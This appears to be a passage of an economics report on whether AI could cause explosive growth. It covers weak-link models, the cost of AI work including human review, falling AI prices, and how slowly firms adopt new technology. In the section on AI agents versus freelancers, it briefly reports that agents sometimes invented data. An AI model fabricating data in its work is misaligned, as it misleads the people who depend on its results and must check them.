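The strength of the feedback loop works like the exponent *r* in the equation for AI capability. If it is above one, output reaches infinity at a finite date, and if it is below one, growth settles at a steady rate. Private business falls just short of the threshold, but its growth rises so slowly towards the final rate that incomes in 2060 are only 13 per cent higher than if growth had never accelerated. In the computer-industry simulation, the explosion takes about 40 years, compared with about 23 in a rough calculation from the initial growth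 rate and the strength of the loop.

Both outcomes in the table assume that the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. If people had to do 3 per cent of tasks forever, growth would eventually fall to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5 per cent a year. In the private-business simulation, growth would follow almost the same path for 75 years whether or not machines eventually took over everything.

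Jones presented newer results in May 2026. The slower simulation had hardly changed, but growth in the faster one reached 13 per cent in 2040 instead of 9.6.

The simulation that predicts an explosion in 2060 begins in 2020 with growth of 4.2 per cent, about twice the actual rate. In effect, it predicts an explosion about 40 years after the whole economy starts to improve like the computer industry, and that improvement has not started yet. But AI could automate work faster than the computer industry's past pace. The slow simulation is no more reliable, because its feedback also depends on ChatGPT's estimates. Jones and Tonetti's approximate formula implies that halving the pace of automation would cut the strength of the loop to about 0.57 and long-run growth from 19 per cent to just over 1 per cent a year.

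### Whether the past is a good guide

Critics of these simulations mostly accept that weak links exist, but they doubt that the next few decades will resemble the ones used to calibrate the model. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that hardly anything in the model is specific to AI, and that an economist could have written it ten years ago. The model has a single stock of ideas that improves machines at every task, so it cannot represent AI improving itself faster than other technologies improve. It also cannot represent researchers concentrating on bottlenecks, although a task that holds back the whole economy would be the most profitable one to automate.

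*Data-Driven Automation* (2026), by Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Bryant Xia, supports Coey's point about bottlenecks with another model, in which machines learn from data that firms collect by using them. If tasks are poor substitutes for one another, capital flows towards the tasks with the least data, where machines lag furthest behind. Machines then catch up at those tasks, and automation keeps spreading.

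The economist Matt Clancy gives the best reply to this in *The Great Inflection*, a 2023 debate with Besiroglu. He points out that firms have always had good reasons to automate whatever was scarce and expensive, and that they spend far more on research than they did a century ago, yet growth has not sped up. Besiroglu answers that earlier machines each took over a small part of production and required costly changes to everything around them, while AI able to do whatever a person can would take over many tasks at once. Clancy's evidence is a good reason to expect steady growth from ordinary automation, but it cannot show how AI that general would affect growth, because none has existed yet.

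Coey also suggests adding to the model "digital workers" whose numbers grow through investment. This would change less than it seems to, because Jones and Tonetti already let machines fully replace people in any task the machines can do cheaply enough. The new element would be a machine that became good at most tasks at about the same time.

Coey's suggestion about shared tasks is more important. In the model, either a person or a machine does each task, so better machines never make people better at the tasks that remain. In practice, an electrician with an AI assistant may find a fault in half the time. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve by 0.5 per cent a year, a figure they chose partly by introspection. This rate sets the growth rate of any economy in which some tasks always need people. If AI assistance raised it to 3 per cent, those tasks would still prevent an explosion,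 but the economy would end up growing faster than it does now.

Besiroglu argues instead that growth could be explosive for a time even if a quarter of tasks could not be automated. He thinks output could rise 10- to 100-fold. The weak-link formula supports a figure near the bottom of this range. Suppose people do every task, and machines then make three-quarters of them practically free. If everyone moves to the remaining quarter, each of those tasks has four times as many workers. Output rises by a further factor of 1.8 at an elasticity of 0.3 because the automated tasks no longer limit it, so the total gain is about sevenfold. At an elasticity of 0.5, the total gain is 16-fold.

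A sevenfold rise would mean growth of about 22 per cent a year if it took ten years, but about 7 per cent if it took 30. The pace of automation therefore matters as much as how far it eventually goes. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) draws the same contrast between Jones and Tonetti's work and the model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in which growth can become infinite despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Clancy and Besiroglu did not agree on the chance that growth would be at least ten times the past century's rate for a decade or more once AI could do most or all human tasks. Besiroglu put it at 65 per cent and Clancy at 10 to 20 per cent.

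In a July 2026 blog post, Bayesian Investor argues that the elasticity between tasks will stop mattering once the weak links no longer involve human labour, which reduces the dispute to a forecast of when that will happen. Bayesian Investor expects robots to do general-purpose work as well as a typical person by about 2030, and growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040. Jones and Tonetti expect that for at least several decades people will still do some tasks, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night or rewiring a renovated building.

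The post is right that the models agree more than their headlines suggest, since growth in Jones and Tonetti's model also explodes once machines can do everything. But its date depends on physical work following the same trend as METR's software tasks, and the post offers little evidence for that beyond some promising results in robot dexterity. Jones's counterexample is the self-driving car. Driverless vehicles completed a desert race organised by the US defence research agency DARPA in 2005, and more than 20 years later people still do most of the driving. This is a reason to doubt that robots will match people at nearly all physical work within four years, although driving is a hard case because mistakes can kill, and today's AI learns new tasks much more easily than the software of 2005.

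### Work that people want other people to do

Some weak links could remain even if machines could do every task. Trammell and Korinek list services in which customers may care who provides them, including childcare, sport, the arts and religious services. Where customers do care, a better robot can't replace the human provider, because part of what they want is a person.

Erdil and Besiroglu find this objection weak, partly because people who raise it may not be imagining AI as flexible as a human worker. Demand for human services can also persist without holding back the rest of the economy. Trammell and Korinek note that people still spend money on horses, long after motor vehicles replaced them for most purposes. But transport no longer depends on horses, so a shortage of them does not slow the economy.

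Human services would limit growth only if people spent most of their income on them. That could happen if machine-made goods became so cheap that people had all they wanted and spent the rest of their money competing for human attention. Total growth is roughly the average growth of everything people buy, weighted by how much they spend on it. If the output of machine-made goods grew by 50 per cent a year but made up only 10 per cent of spending, while human services made up the rest and did not grow, the economy would grow by only 5 per cent.

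Nobody knows whether people would spend their money this way. Current spending is a poor guide, because most people who buy services from other people don't have a machine that could do the job equally well. Someone who pays an accountant today may not care whether the accountant is human, while a parent choosing a nursery may care a great deal that the staff are human.

This kind of demand would also do little to slow growth in the number of machines. Building robots, chips and power stations requires mining, manufacturing and construction, and customers rarely care who does that work. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines build more machines without human help, but consumer goods still require labour. If labour always received two-thirds of consumer spending, a stock of machines growing at 30 per cent a year would raise consumption by about 10 per cent a year. If machines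 were harder to substitute for labour than this assumes, consumption would eventually grow only as fast as people became more productive, while the number of machines kept growing.

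## Labour costs and the decision to automate

Even if machines could do every task, firms would not use them where people cost less. Low wages could therefore slow automation in much of the world and delay an explosion in economic growth. Low wages matter much less for an explosion in AI capability, because AI researchers are among the best-paid workers and their employers will pay a great deal for machines that can do the same work.

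### When a machine is worth using

Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, built the decision to automate into a model of growth. New inventions reduce the need for labour but require more capital, so firms adopt them only where a machine costs less than the workers it replaces. Countries with high productivity, and therefore high wages, adopt the machines and become even more productive. Poorer countries keep using labour and fall further behind.

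Jones and Tonetti state the automation condition in terms of what a dollar buys. A firm uses a machine for a task when

*machine's output per hour ÷ its hourly cost ≥ worker's output per hour ÷ hourly wage*

Suppose a clerk earns $30 an hour and processes 30 invoices in that time, or one per dollar. A machine that costs $10 an hour and processes 20 invoices is slower, but it processes two per dollar, so the firm uses the machine. If the clerk earned $5 an hour, the clerk would process six invoices per dollar, and the firm would keep the clerk. A task that machines can do may therefore stay with people for years.

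### What a usable result costs

The price of an AI system is only part of the cost of using it, because someone usually has to check its work. Suppose a task takes a person two hours at $40 an hour, for a total of $80. An AI system can attempt it for $5, checking each attempt takes $15 worth of a person's time, and half of the attempts are good enough. On average, the firm pays for two attempts and two checks to get a usable result, which comes to $40. Even if the AI were free, a usable result would still cost $30 in human labour.

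In a country where the wage is $4 an hour, the worker costs only $8 and each check costs $1.50. The AI costs as much as before, so a usable result from it costs $13 and the firm keeps the worker. The firm would switch to AI only if each attempt cost less than $2.50.

More generally, AI is the cheaper choice when

*m < w × (p × h − v)*

Here *m* is the price of one attempt, *w* is the hourly wage, *p* is the share of attempts that succeed, *h* is the hours the task takes a person, and *v* is the hours needed to check an attempt. In the example, the part in brackets is 0.625 hours, so AI is worth using if an attempt costs less than 37.5 minutes of wages. The break-even price falls in proportion to the wage. But if fewer than about 19 per cent of attempts succeeded, AI would not be worth using at any wage, even if it were free, because checking the failures would take longer than doing the task.

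The formula assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. If the AI tends to fail repeatedly for the same reason, the firm may do better to let it try once and give the tasks it fails to a person. In the example, that would cost an average of $60 at the higher wage.

A firm could save money by not checking the AI's work, but mistakes would then reach customers. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates when that risk is worth taking. In one example, checking a draft takes five minutes on average and fixing an error takes ten, but dealing with the consequences of an unnoticed error takes ten hours. Checking is then worthwhile if more than about 0.85 per cent of drafts contain an error. To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below that, the firm would have to check 352 similar drafts and find no errors. Firms are therefore likely to keep paying for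 checks for some time after AI becomes reliable enough not to need them.

### High wages and automation in the past

The economic historian Robert Allen argued in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009) that Britain industrialised first because its wages were high and its coal was cheap. His best-known example is the spinning jenny, which let one person spin many threads at once. He calculated that buying a jenny earned a return of about 38 per cent a year in Britain and 2.5 per cent in France, and lost money in India.

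Critics dispute the wages behind this account. Judy Stephenson found in 2018 that London building contractors kept part of the daily rates that historians had treated as workers' pay, so builders earned perhaps 20 to 30 per cent less than Allen's sources implied. In *Spinning the Industrial Revolution* (2019), Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider found that hand spinners, who were mostly women and children, earned very little. If so, the jenny replaced some of the lowest-paid workers in Britain. Other researchers recalculated the returns and concluded that the jenny would have paid for itself in France too. Allen has defended his figures, but the dispute makes the jenny weak evidence that high wages drove automation.

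Modern evidence is stronger. In *Demographics and Automation* (2022), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that countries with faster-ageing populations installed more industrial robots, and that ageing accounted for roughly a third of the differences between countries. They attribute this to a growing shortage of middle-aged workers, who do much of the manual work in factories.

The end of the US bracero programme provides a more direct test. The programme had brought in about half a million seasonal farm workers from Mexico before the government closed it at the end of 1964. Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel (2018) found that the closure did not measurably raise the wages of American farm workers. Tomato growers instead switched to harvesting machines that already existed, and within a few years machines picked nearly all of California's tomatoes for processing. Growers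 tended to produce less of the crops that no machine could pick. Scarce labour can therefore speed up the use of an existing machine, but it may not produce a new one quickly.

*Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), by Maja Svanberg and colleagues, applied the automation condition to computer vision. It found that the tasks worth automating accounted for only 23 per cent of the wages paid in the United States for tasks that computer vision could do. In one example, a small bakery employs five bakers at $48,000 a year each, and they spend about 6 per cent of their time checking ingredients by eye. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year, less than the cost of a vision system. Even if the cost of vision systems halved every year, people would still be cheaper at some vision tasks in 2042.

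These estimates are now mainly of historical interest because they assumed each firm would pay to train a system for its own task. A general-purpose model can now inspect a photograph of flour without special training. But the bakery would still have to install cameras and connect them to its other equipment, and a small firm has few hours of labour over which to spread these costs.

### What AI agents and people cost

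For most office work, AI is already far cheaper than a person if nobody checks the result. *GDPval*, an OpenAI study (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), compared AI with experienced professionals on 220 tasks from 44 mainly digital occupations. On average, a task took a professional nearly seven hours and cost $361. GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper, or about 76 cents a task.

Including the cost of review made the saving much smaller. A professional needed 109 minutes, worth $86, to assess a piece of work. Professionals preferred GPT-5's version to a human one only 39 per cent of the time. If people tried GPT-5 once and redid the failures themselves, the average cost fell from $361 to about $305. If they kept trying until GPT-5 succeeded, it fell to about $220.

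Making GPT-5 free would have saved less than $2 more. A perfect model whose work still needed the same review would have cost about $87 per task, so reliability mattered far more than price. The same formula also weakens the argument from low wages. With repeated attempts, GPT-5 would have been slightly cheaper than professionals who earned a fiftieth of the US wage, or about $1 an hour.

These estimates count AI work as a failure if it is usable but worse than the human version, which puts AI at a disadvantage. But they also leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, and the tasks came with clear instructions, both of which favour AI. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers removed some of the context.

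AI agents have become much more reliable at short, routine tasks. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) reports that the best agent in 2024 completed 43 per cent of 690 office tasks, and that Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7 per cent at a cost of 35.5 cents per task. A worker paid $40 an hour earns that much in about half a minute, and one paid $4 an hour earns it in a little over five minutes. Claude Fable 5 also took a harmful action, such as emailing the wrong person, in 1.9 per cent of tasks. That is more than twice the rate below which checking stops being worthwhile in Lijo's example, so a firm for which such mistakes were equally costly would still need people to check the work.

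*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared AI agents with 48 freelancers on 16 tasks, including data analysis and design. A person cost $24.79 per task and an agent between $0.94 and $2.39, but the agents produced worse work and sometimes invented data. At a tenth of the wage, a person would have cost about as much as the most expensive agent, not counting the cost of checking the agent's work. Freelancers who used AI to help with parts of their usual process worked 24.3 per cent more efficiently, while AI slowed those who handed over whole tasks by 17.7 per cent, largely because they had to check and debug the results.

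Where a computer can do much of the checking, automation may cost less than even the lowest-paid labour. *AgentSynth* (2025) describes a system that creates practice tasks for computer-using agents and uses another AI model as the checker. Each task cost about 10 cents. People spent about 4.4 hours per task on an earlier dataset, which would cost $8.80 even at $2 an hour.

However, some companies now spend more on AI than on the people who use it. *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents Than It’d Cost Them* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at Nvidia, as saying that his team spends far more on computing than on employees. It also cites a report that Uber's engineers had used up the company's 2026 AI budget by April. AI could still cost less per task than people do, because engineers may run agents on work that nobody would have paid a person to do. The high total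 spending suggests that companies with expensive staff will pay for a great deal of AI.

AI is already substituting for some human labour. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, one in five US workers said in a 2026 survey that AI now did work they had once given to a colleague or contractor.

### How fast AI is getting cheaper

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, answering graduate-level science questions with 75 per cent accuracy cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

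Prices fall fastest for abilities that AI has just acquired. The cost of reaching a new level of performance initially falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, but two years later the rate is only 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up.

The price of the best available AI has not fallen in the same way. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the total cost of running benchmarks had stayed flat or risen, because the strongest models were larger and did more reasoning. The price of a fixed ability matters more for the automation condition, since a system that processes invoices does not need to be able to win a mathematics competition. But firms that want AI to do increasingly hard work may not see their bills fall.

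Longer tasks can also cancel out lower prices. Quartz (2026) describes a Stanford study in which agents used 1,000 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) for coding tasks as for ordinary chat and code reasoning. Prices falling 13-fold a year would take nearly three years to offset that increase. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's article adds that AI companies are losing money, so investors may be paying for part of the price fall. Another commenter expects the full cost of usable work, including retries and human approval, to fall much more slowly. The review costs in GDPval support that view.

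Future prices also depend on whether the supply of AI grows faster than demand. Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the chips produced from 2025 to 2027 could run enough of today's best agents to work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. If demand falls short of this supply, competition should push prices down. If AI remains scarce, companies will sell it to the customers who pay the most, which will delay the automation of low-wage work.

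### Wages as automation spreads

Automation also changes the wages that machines have to compete with. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) describe a race between automation, which pushes workers out of tasks, and investment in machines, which makes workers more valuable in the tasks that remain. They rank tasks by complexity, which they suggest measuring by the computing power a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines can do more complex tasks over time.

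In their simplest model, a unit of machinery and a unit of labour are equally productive at any task both can do. Suppose there are four units of machinery for every unit of labour. While machines can do only 70 per cent of tasks, workers are scarce in the other 30 per cent and earn high wages. Once machines can do more than 80 per cent, there are more workers than the remaining tasks require, so some have to compete with machines, and wages fall to what a machine costs for the same work. If investment then raises the ratio to nine to one, the threshold rises to 90 per cent and workers become scarce again.

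Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

- If machines take over a constant share of the remaining tasks each year, output and wages keep rising at about the pace of the past century.
- If machines can do everything within 20 years, growth becomes much faster, but wages collapse.
- If full automation takes only five years, growth reaches roughly ten times its rate in the first scenario, and wages collapse sooner.
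- If AI quickly automates many tasks but a long tail of harder ones remains, wages collapse and then recover as investment catches up.

In the two full-automation scenarios in Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), wages rise at first, then collapse before machines can do everything. The results depend on how many very complex tasks people do, which nobody has measured. Wages could hold up if society reserved enough jobs for people, such as judge and priest.

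In this model, rapid automation makes wages collapse only once machines are plentiful enough to do most of the work. Low wages could slow further automation by making people more competitive with machines, but output can still grow quickly because investment can increase the number of machines, whatever people earn.

If a shortage of workers was holding back growth instead, firms would compete for them and wages would rise until machines became worth buying. *Machines as Engines of Growth* (Zeira, 2006) explains industrialisation through a feedback loop in which high wages encourage firms to use machines and machines raise wages further. The process starts only in economies that are productive enough, and employers with monopoly power can stifle it by keeping wages low. In a country with many underemployed people, firms could also hire cheap labour for years before wages rose much.

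### How long cheap labour could delay automation

Since the break-even price is proportional to the wage, a firm that pays a tenth of the wage automates later, by the time it takes AI to become ten times cheaper. Suppose AI can first do the two-hour task in the earlier example at $1,000 an attempt, and the price then falls 13-fold a year. Firms that pay $40 an hour would switch to AI after about 17 months, when an attempt costs $25. Firms that pay $4 an hour would switch about 11 months later, when an attempt costs $2.50.

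| Fall in the machine's cost | Delay if wages are 10 times lower | Delay if wages are 20 times lower |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold a year | 11 months | 14 months |
| 4.7-fold a year | 18 months | 23 months |
| Twofold a year | 3.3 years | 4.3 years |
| 10 per cent a year | 22 years | 28 years |

For office work, low wages are therefore a weak argument against a near-term growth explosion. Even if AI prices only halved each year, a twentyfold difference in wages would delay automation by little more than four years. A low success rate or slow checking could delay it much longer, but this would affect rich countries too, because the costs of doing the work and checking it both rise with wages.

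Low wages could delay the automation of physical work much longer, since a robot needs a body as well as software. If a robot cost $60,000, lasted five years and worked 4,000 hours a year, it would cost $3 an hour before electricity, repairs and supervision. If it worked half as fast as a person, it would cost $6 for each hour of human work it replaced. It would then be far cheaper than a worker earning $40 an hour but more expensive than one earning $4.

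Better software could close some of this gap. If the same robot learned to work as fast as a person, its cost would fall back to $3. After that, savings would have to come mainly from cheaper or longer-lasting hardware, and hardware prices usually fall slowly. Roodman and Bye found that AI has been getting cheaper 18 times as fast as lithium batteries, which many mobile robots use. If the cost of robots fell by only 10 per cent a year, a tenfold difference in wages would delay automation by two decades. Robots that built other robots might bring costs down faster.

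A growth explosion could begin in high-income countries alone. They produce well over half of the world's output at market prices, so rapid automation there could greatly raise world growth. But they import many of their minerals, components and manufactured goods from lower-wage countries. If firms in those countries kept using people, the supply of materials for robots and chips could grow only as fast as the firms hired and trained workers, until rising wages or cheaper robots made automation worthwhile there too.

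## How quickly AI is adopted

Firms rarely start using a machine as soon as it becomes cheaper than a worker. They have to buy it, learn to use it and often rearrange other work around it. These delays could hold back an explosion in economic growth for years or decades. They matter much less for an explosion in AI capability, because AI companies use their own tools from the start.

### Access, use and reorganisation

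Giving staff access to a chatbot does not raise a firm's output much, and neither does having them do some of their work with it. If an employee uses AI for 1.5 hours of a 40-hour week and gets three hours' work done in that time, the saving is less than 4 per cent of the week. To save much more, the firm has to hand over whole processes to AI and change the jobs of the people who check, approve and sell the results.

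The best-known example of such a reorganisation is the electrification of factories. The economic historian Paul David described it in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) because he thought it held lessons for computers. According to History News Network's summary of his account, electric light bulbs were available by 1879 and New York and London had power stations by 1881, but in 1900 there was little sign that electricity was making business more efficient.

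A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove machines on several floors through shafts and belts. At first, owners replaced the engine with an electric motor, or used one motor for each group of machines, and left the building as it was. In the 1920s they began to build factories in which every machine had its own motor. Machines no longer had to stand near a shaft, so firms could arrange them on a single floor in the order the work required. Materials moved faster, and one department could stop without shutting down the others. Electric motors also saved energy, but *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) considers the extra output from the same workers and equipment more important.

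The productivity gains from electricity came late and then quickly. Electricity supplied just over half of the power used in US factories in 1919 and nearly 80 per cent in 1929, according to David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999). Total factor productivity in manufacturing had grown by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades. In the 1920s it grew by more than 5 per cent a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

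Factory owners had good reasons to wait to electrify. Their steam-powered plants still worked, and replacing them early would have lost money. Electricity also became much cheaper only after about 1914. David and Wright partly credit the productivity surge to the end of mass immigration, which raised wages and led firms to hire and use workers more carefully.

Even in that decade, total factor productivity in the whole private economy rose by only about 22 per cent, or 2 per cent a year, which is far from explosive growth. But electric motors replaced steam engines and left people doing most of the work, so electrification is a better guide to how long reorganisation takes than to how much AI could raise productivity.

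### How long earlier technologies took

Electricity was not unusually slow to spread. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended this work to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones, and found an average of 41 years. The lag fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000.

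These figures measure how long a technology takes to arrive in a country. Wide and productive use comes later, and Fink and colleagues find that developing economies use technologies only about half as intensively as rich ones. Part of the fall to 15 years may come from the data, because a technology invented in 2005 is too recent to show a 40-year lag. However, the averages include many poor countries, and a growth explosion could begin in a few rich ones.

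Official statistics may also miss some of the early benefit. If a firm pays ten people to spend a year redesigning its work around AI, the national accounts record their wages but mostly not the value of the new design. Measured productivity therefore looks too low during the redesign, and its growth looks too high once the redesign pays off. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) named this pattern in *The Productivity J-Curve*, after its shape on a graph. When they counted such investments tied to computer hardware and software, US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent higher than the official figure.

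In an earlier version, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) put the gap at 11.3 per cent at the end of 2004, so it grew by about 0.3 percentage points a year over the next 13 years. An error of that size could hide the early effects of AI but not a takeoff.

### How much firms use AI in late 2026

The most frequent official data on AI use come from the US Census Bureau, which surveys businesses every two weeks. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that 3.7 per cent of firms used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023, and about 10 per cent did in late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about use in any business function, which raised the measured rate to about 18 per cent. By this broader measure, use rose from 17.3 per cent that month to 24.6 per cent in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

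Firms have adopted AI a little faster than they planned. In the first months of 2026, between 20 and 23 per cent of U.S. firms expected to be using it within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Levels were similar in the European Union, where Eurostat found that 13.5 per cent of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2024 and 20 per cent did in 2025.

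AI use is much more common in large firms and office-based industries. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) calculated from the Census data that 40.7 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI by October 2026, compared with 21.1 per cent of those with five to nine. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* gives the May rate as 39.7 per cent in the information sector and about 14 per cent in retail.

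These numbers allow a rough forecast. The share of firms that use a new technology often follows an S-shaped curve:

*share = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))*

Here *t₀* is the date when half of firms use the technology, and *k* is the speed at which it spreads. On this curve, the ratio of users to non-users grows by the same percentage every year. In the US data, this ratio grew by about 65 per cent a year under both the old question and the new one. If that continued and every firm eventually used AI, half of US firms would be using it by about the end of 2028 and 90 per cent by 2033.

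But a firm counts as a user even if one employee asked a chatbot one question. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses Census data from the winter of 2025–26, found that 57 per cent of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions listed in the survey. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 US executives and describe adoption as widespread but shallow. Most firms had bought subscriptions, but few had invested much in new equipment.

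*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), the largest international survey, found similar results among nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69 per cent of their firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the past three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by a total of 1.4 per cent and cut employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three years.

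The 69 per cent is far above the Census figure for the same winter. A Federal Reserve (2026) note compares the main surveys. According to TechInformed, the note attributes such gaps to differences in who is surveyed, how the question is worded and how much use counts as adoption, and says some respondents may want to appear up to date. The surveys' findings on AI's effects are more alike. In the Census survey, 95.7 per cent of firms reported that AI had not changed their total employment in the past six months.

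These results are strong evidence that AI had not changed most firms by early 2026, but weaker evidence about the future. The four-country survey ran between November 2025 and January 2026, according to American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*. For most of the three years the survey asked about, AI could do much less than it can now. An S-shaped adoption curve is also nearly flat at the start, whether adoption takes five years or fifty.

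### More code, but not much more software

Programmers were among the first to use AI heavily. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its output per engineer within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to its code, and gave its 802 developers as much AI as they wanted. Output reached roughly double only in the tenth month. Developers produced about 12 per cent more when they first used AI, and the gain grew with experience.

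The extra code then had to be reviewed. Each reviewer handled about twice as many changes as before and increasingly approved them without comment. The company added automated review, which soon covered more changes than human review did. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, so quality did not obviously fall. The company had reorganised part of its work around AI in under a year, far faster than factories reorganised around electricity. But it was unusually keen on AI, and the gains were concentrated in newer projects, with hardly any in older code.

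Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work of more than 100,000 developers from the first line of code to the finished product. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The effect of the tools shrank at each stage.

| Stage of work | Output with all AI tools, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
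| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

The 180 per cent rise in commits therefore led to only a 30 per cent rise in releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to reviewing code and launching products, which people still do. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for tasks across the economy.

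Customer uptake was another obstacle. The number of new apps rose in most of the four large app marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise in any of them. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may need more time to find them. The study does not cover software that companies write for their own use, where extra code could have been more useful.

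### Institutions and legal permission

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that delays like these will set the pace of change. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and adopting those products. Each has its own speed limit, so rapid progress in methods need not bring rapid economic change. They expect the transformative effects of AI to take decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

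In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than capability does. One of their examples is that AI may find promising drugs much faster, but testing a drug in clinical trials takes years. They treat this as a problem to work on and ask, for instance, whether computer simulations could replace some of the tests.

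If institutions set the pace of AI adoption, reforming them would speed up growth, and the more AI could do, the more a country would lose by refusing to reform. This makes a forecast that adoption will take decades less certain. The argument that adoption will be slow is strongest where delay protects people from real harm or protects a group with the power to block change.

Some uses of AI also need legal permission. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Doctors supervise the system closely at first, and the supervision loosens in stages. Close supervision at the start lets a state permit a new use before the AI has a long safety record. But the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. If every group of drugs in every US state needed its own pilot, the process could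 take many years.

Governments can also withdraw permission. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo's own safety data suggest that its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers do, but that was not enough to prevent the ban, because the cars had made a kind of mistake that human drivers rarely make. The ban did not cover city streets, where Waymo was still providing more than half a million rides a week.

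Liability can slow adoption even where the law allows AI to do the work. A hospital that relies on an AI diagnosis may have to pay for the AI's mistakes, and insurers have few past claims to base premiums on. The hospital may therefore keep a doctor to approve each diagnosis, and the doctor's time then limits how many patients the hospital can treat. This problem should shrink as insurers collect data, but they can collect it only from organisations willing to use AI before the risks are well known.

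### Why AI could spread faster

Firms can start using AI without building anything. WIPO (2026), the UN agency for intellectual property, points out that ChatGPT had 100 million users within months of its release, while the telegraph took decades to spread around the world. The ratio of US firms that use AI to those that don't is growing by about 65 per cent a year. The ratio of electric to non-electric power in factories grew by about 15 per cent a year in the 1920s. This comparison makes AI adoption look more impressive than it is, because factories that ran on electricity depended on it all day, while many firms that use AI hardly depend on it.

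Improvements to AI can also reach existing users immediately. A factory had to buy new motors to benefit from better ones, but a firm can switch to a better AI model in minutes. He and colleagues, however, found no clear jump in the gains from AI after any of three major model releases, although they could not see which model each developer was using.

AI could also help to install itself, which no earlier technology could do. An AI agent can write the software that connects it to a firm's old systems, describe how the firm works and train the staff. The time this saves depends on how much work is left for people. If AI did half of a ten-year reorganisation almost instantly, the rest would still take five years; if it did nine-tenths, the rest would take one year. Managers would still have to decide whom to trust with what, renegotiate contracts and persuade employees to co-operate, and AI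 can do little to hurry a manager who does not want to change. The software company's use of automated review is an early example of AI removing a bottleneck that AI had created, but there is little evidence yet from other industries.

New firms could avoid reorganisation by building their work around AI from the start. Many of the gains from electricity came from new factories, and Yotzov and colleagues find that younger firms already use AI more. An AI-run firm with a few human employees could expand by running more copies of its software, without hiring and training people. If it had much lower costs, established firms would have to copy it or lose customers.

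Even so, new firms need time to grow. One that started with 0.1 per cent of a market and doubled its share every year would need about nine years to reach half, and one that quadrupled its share every year would need about four and a half. New firms would also need customers, licences and, in many industries, factories or land that established firms already own. The number of new apps has risen but their use has not, which suggests that cheap production alone does not win customers. Competition from AI-run firms is therefore most likely to shorten the lag in business services and software, where customers can switch easily and few activities need a licence.

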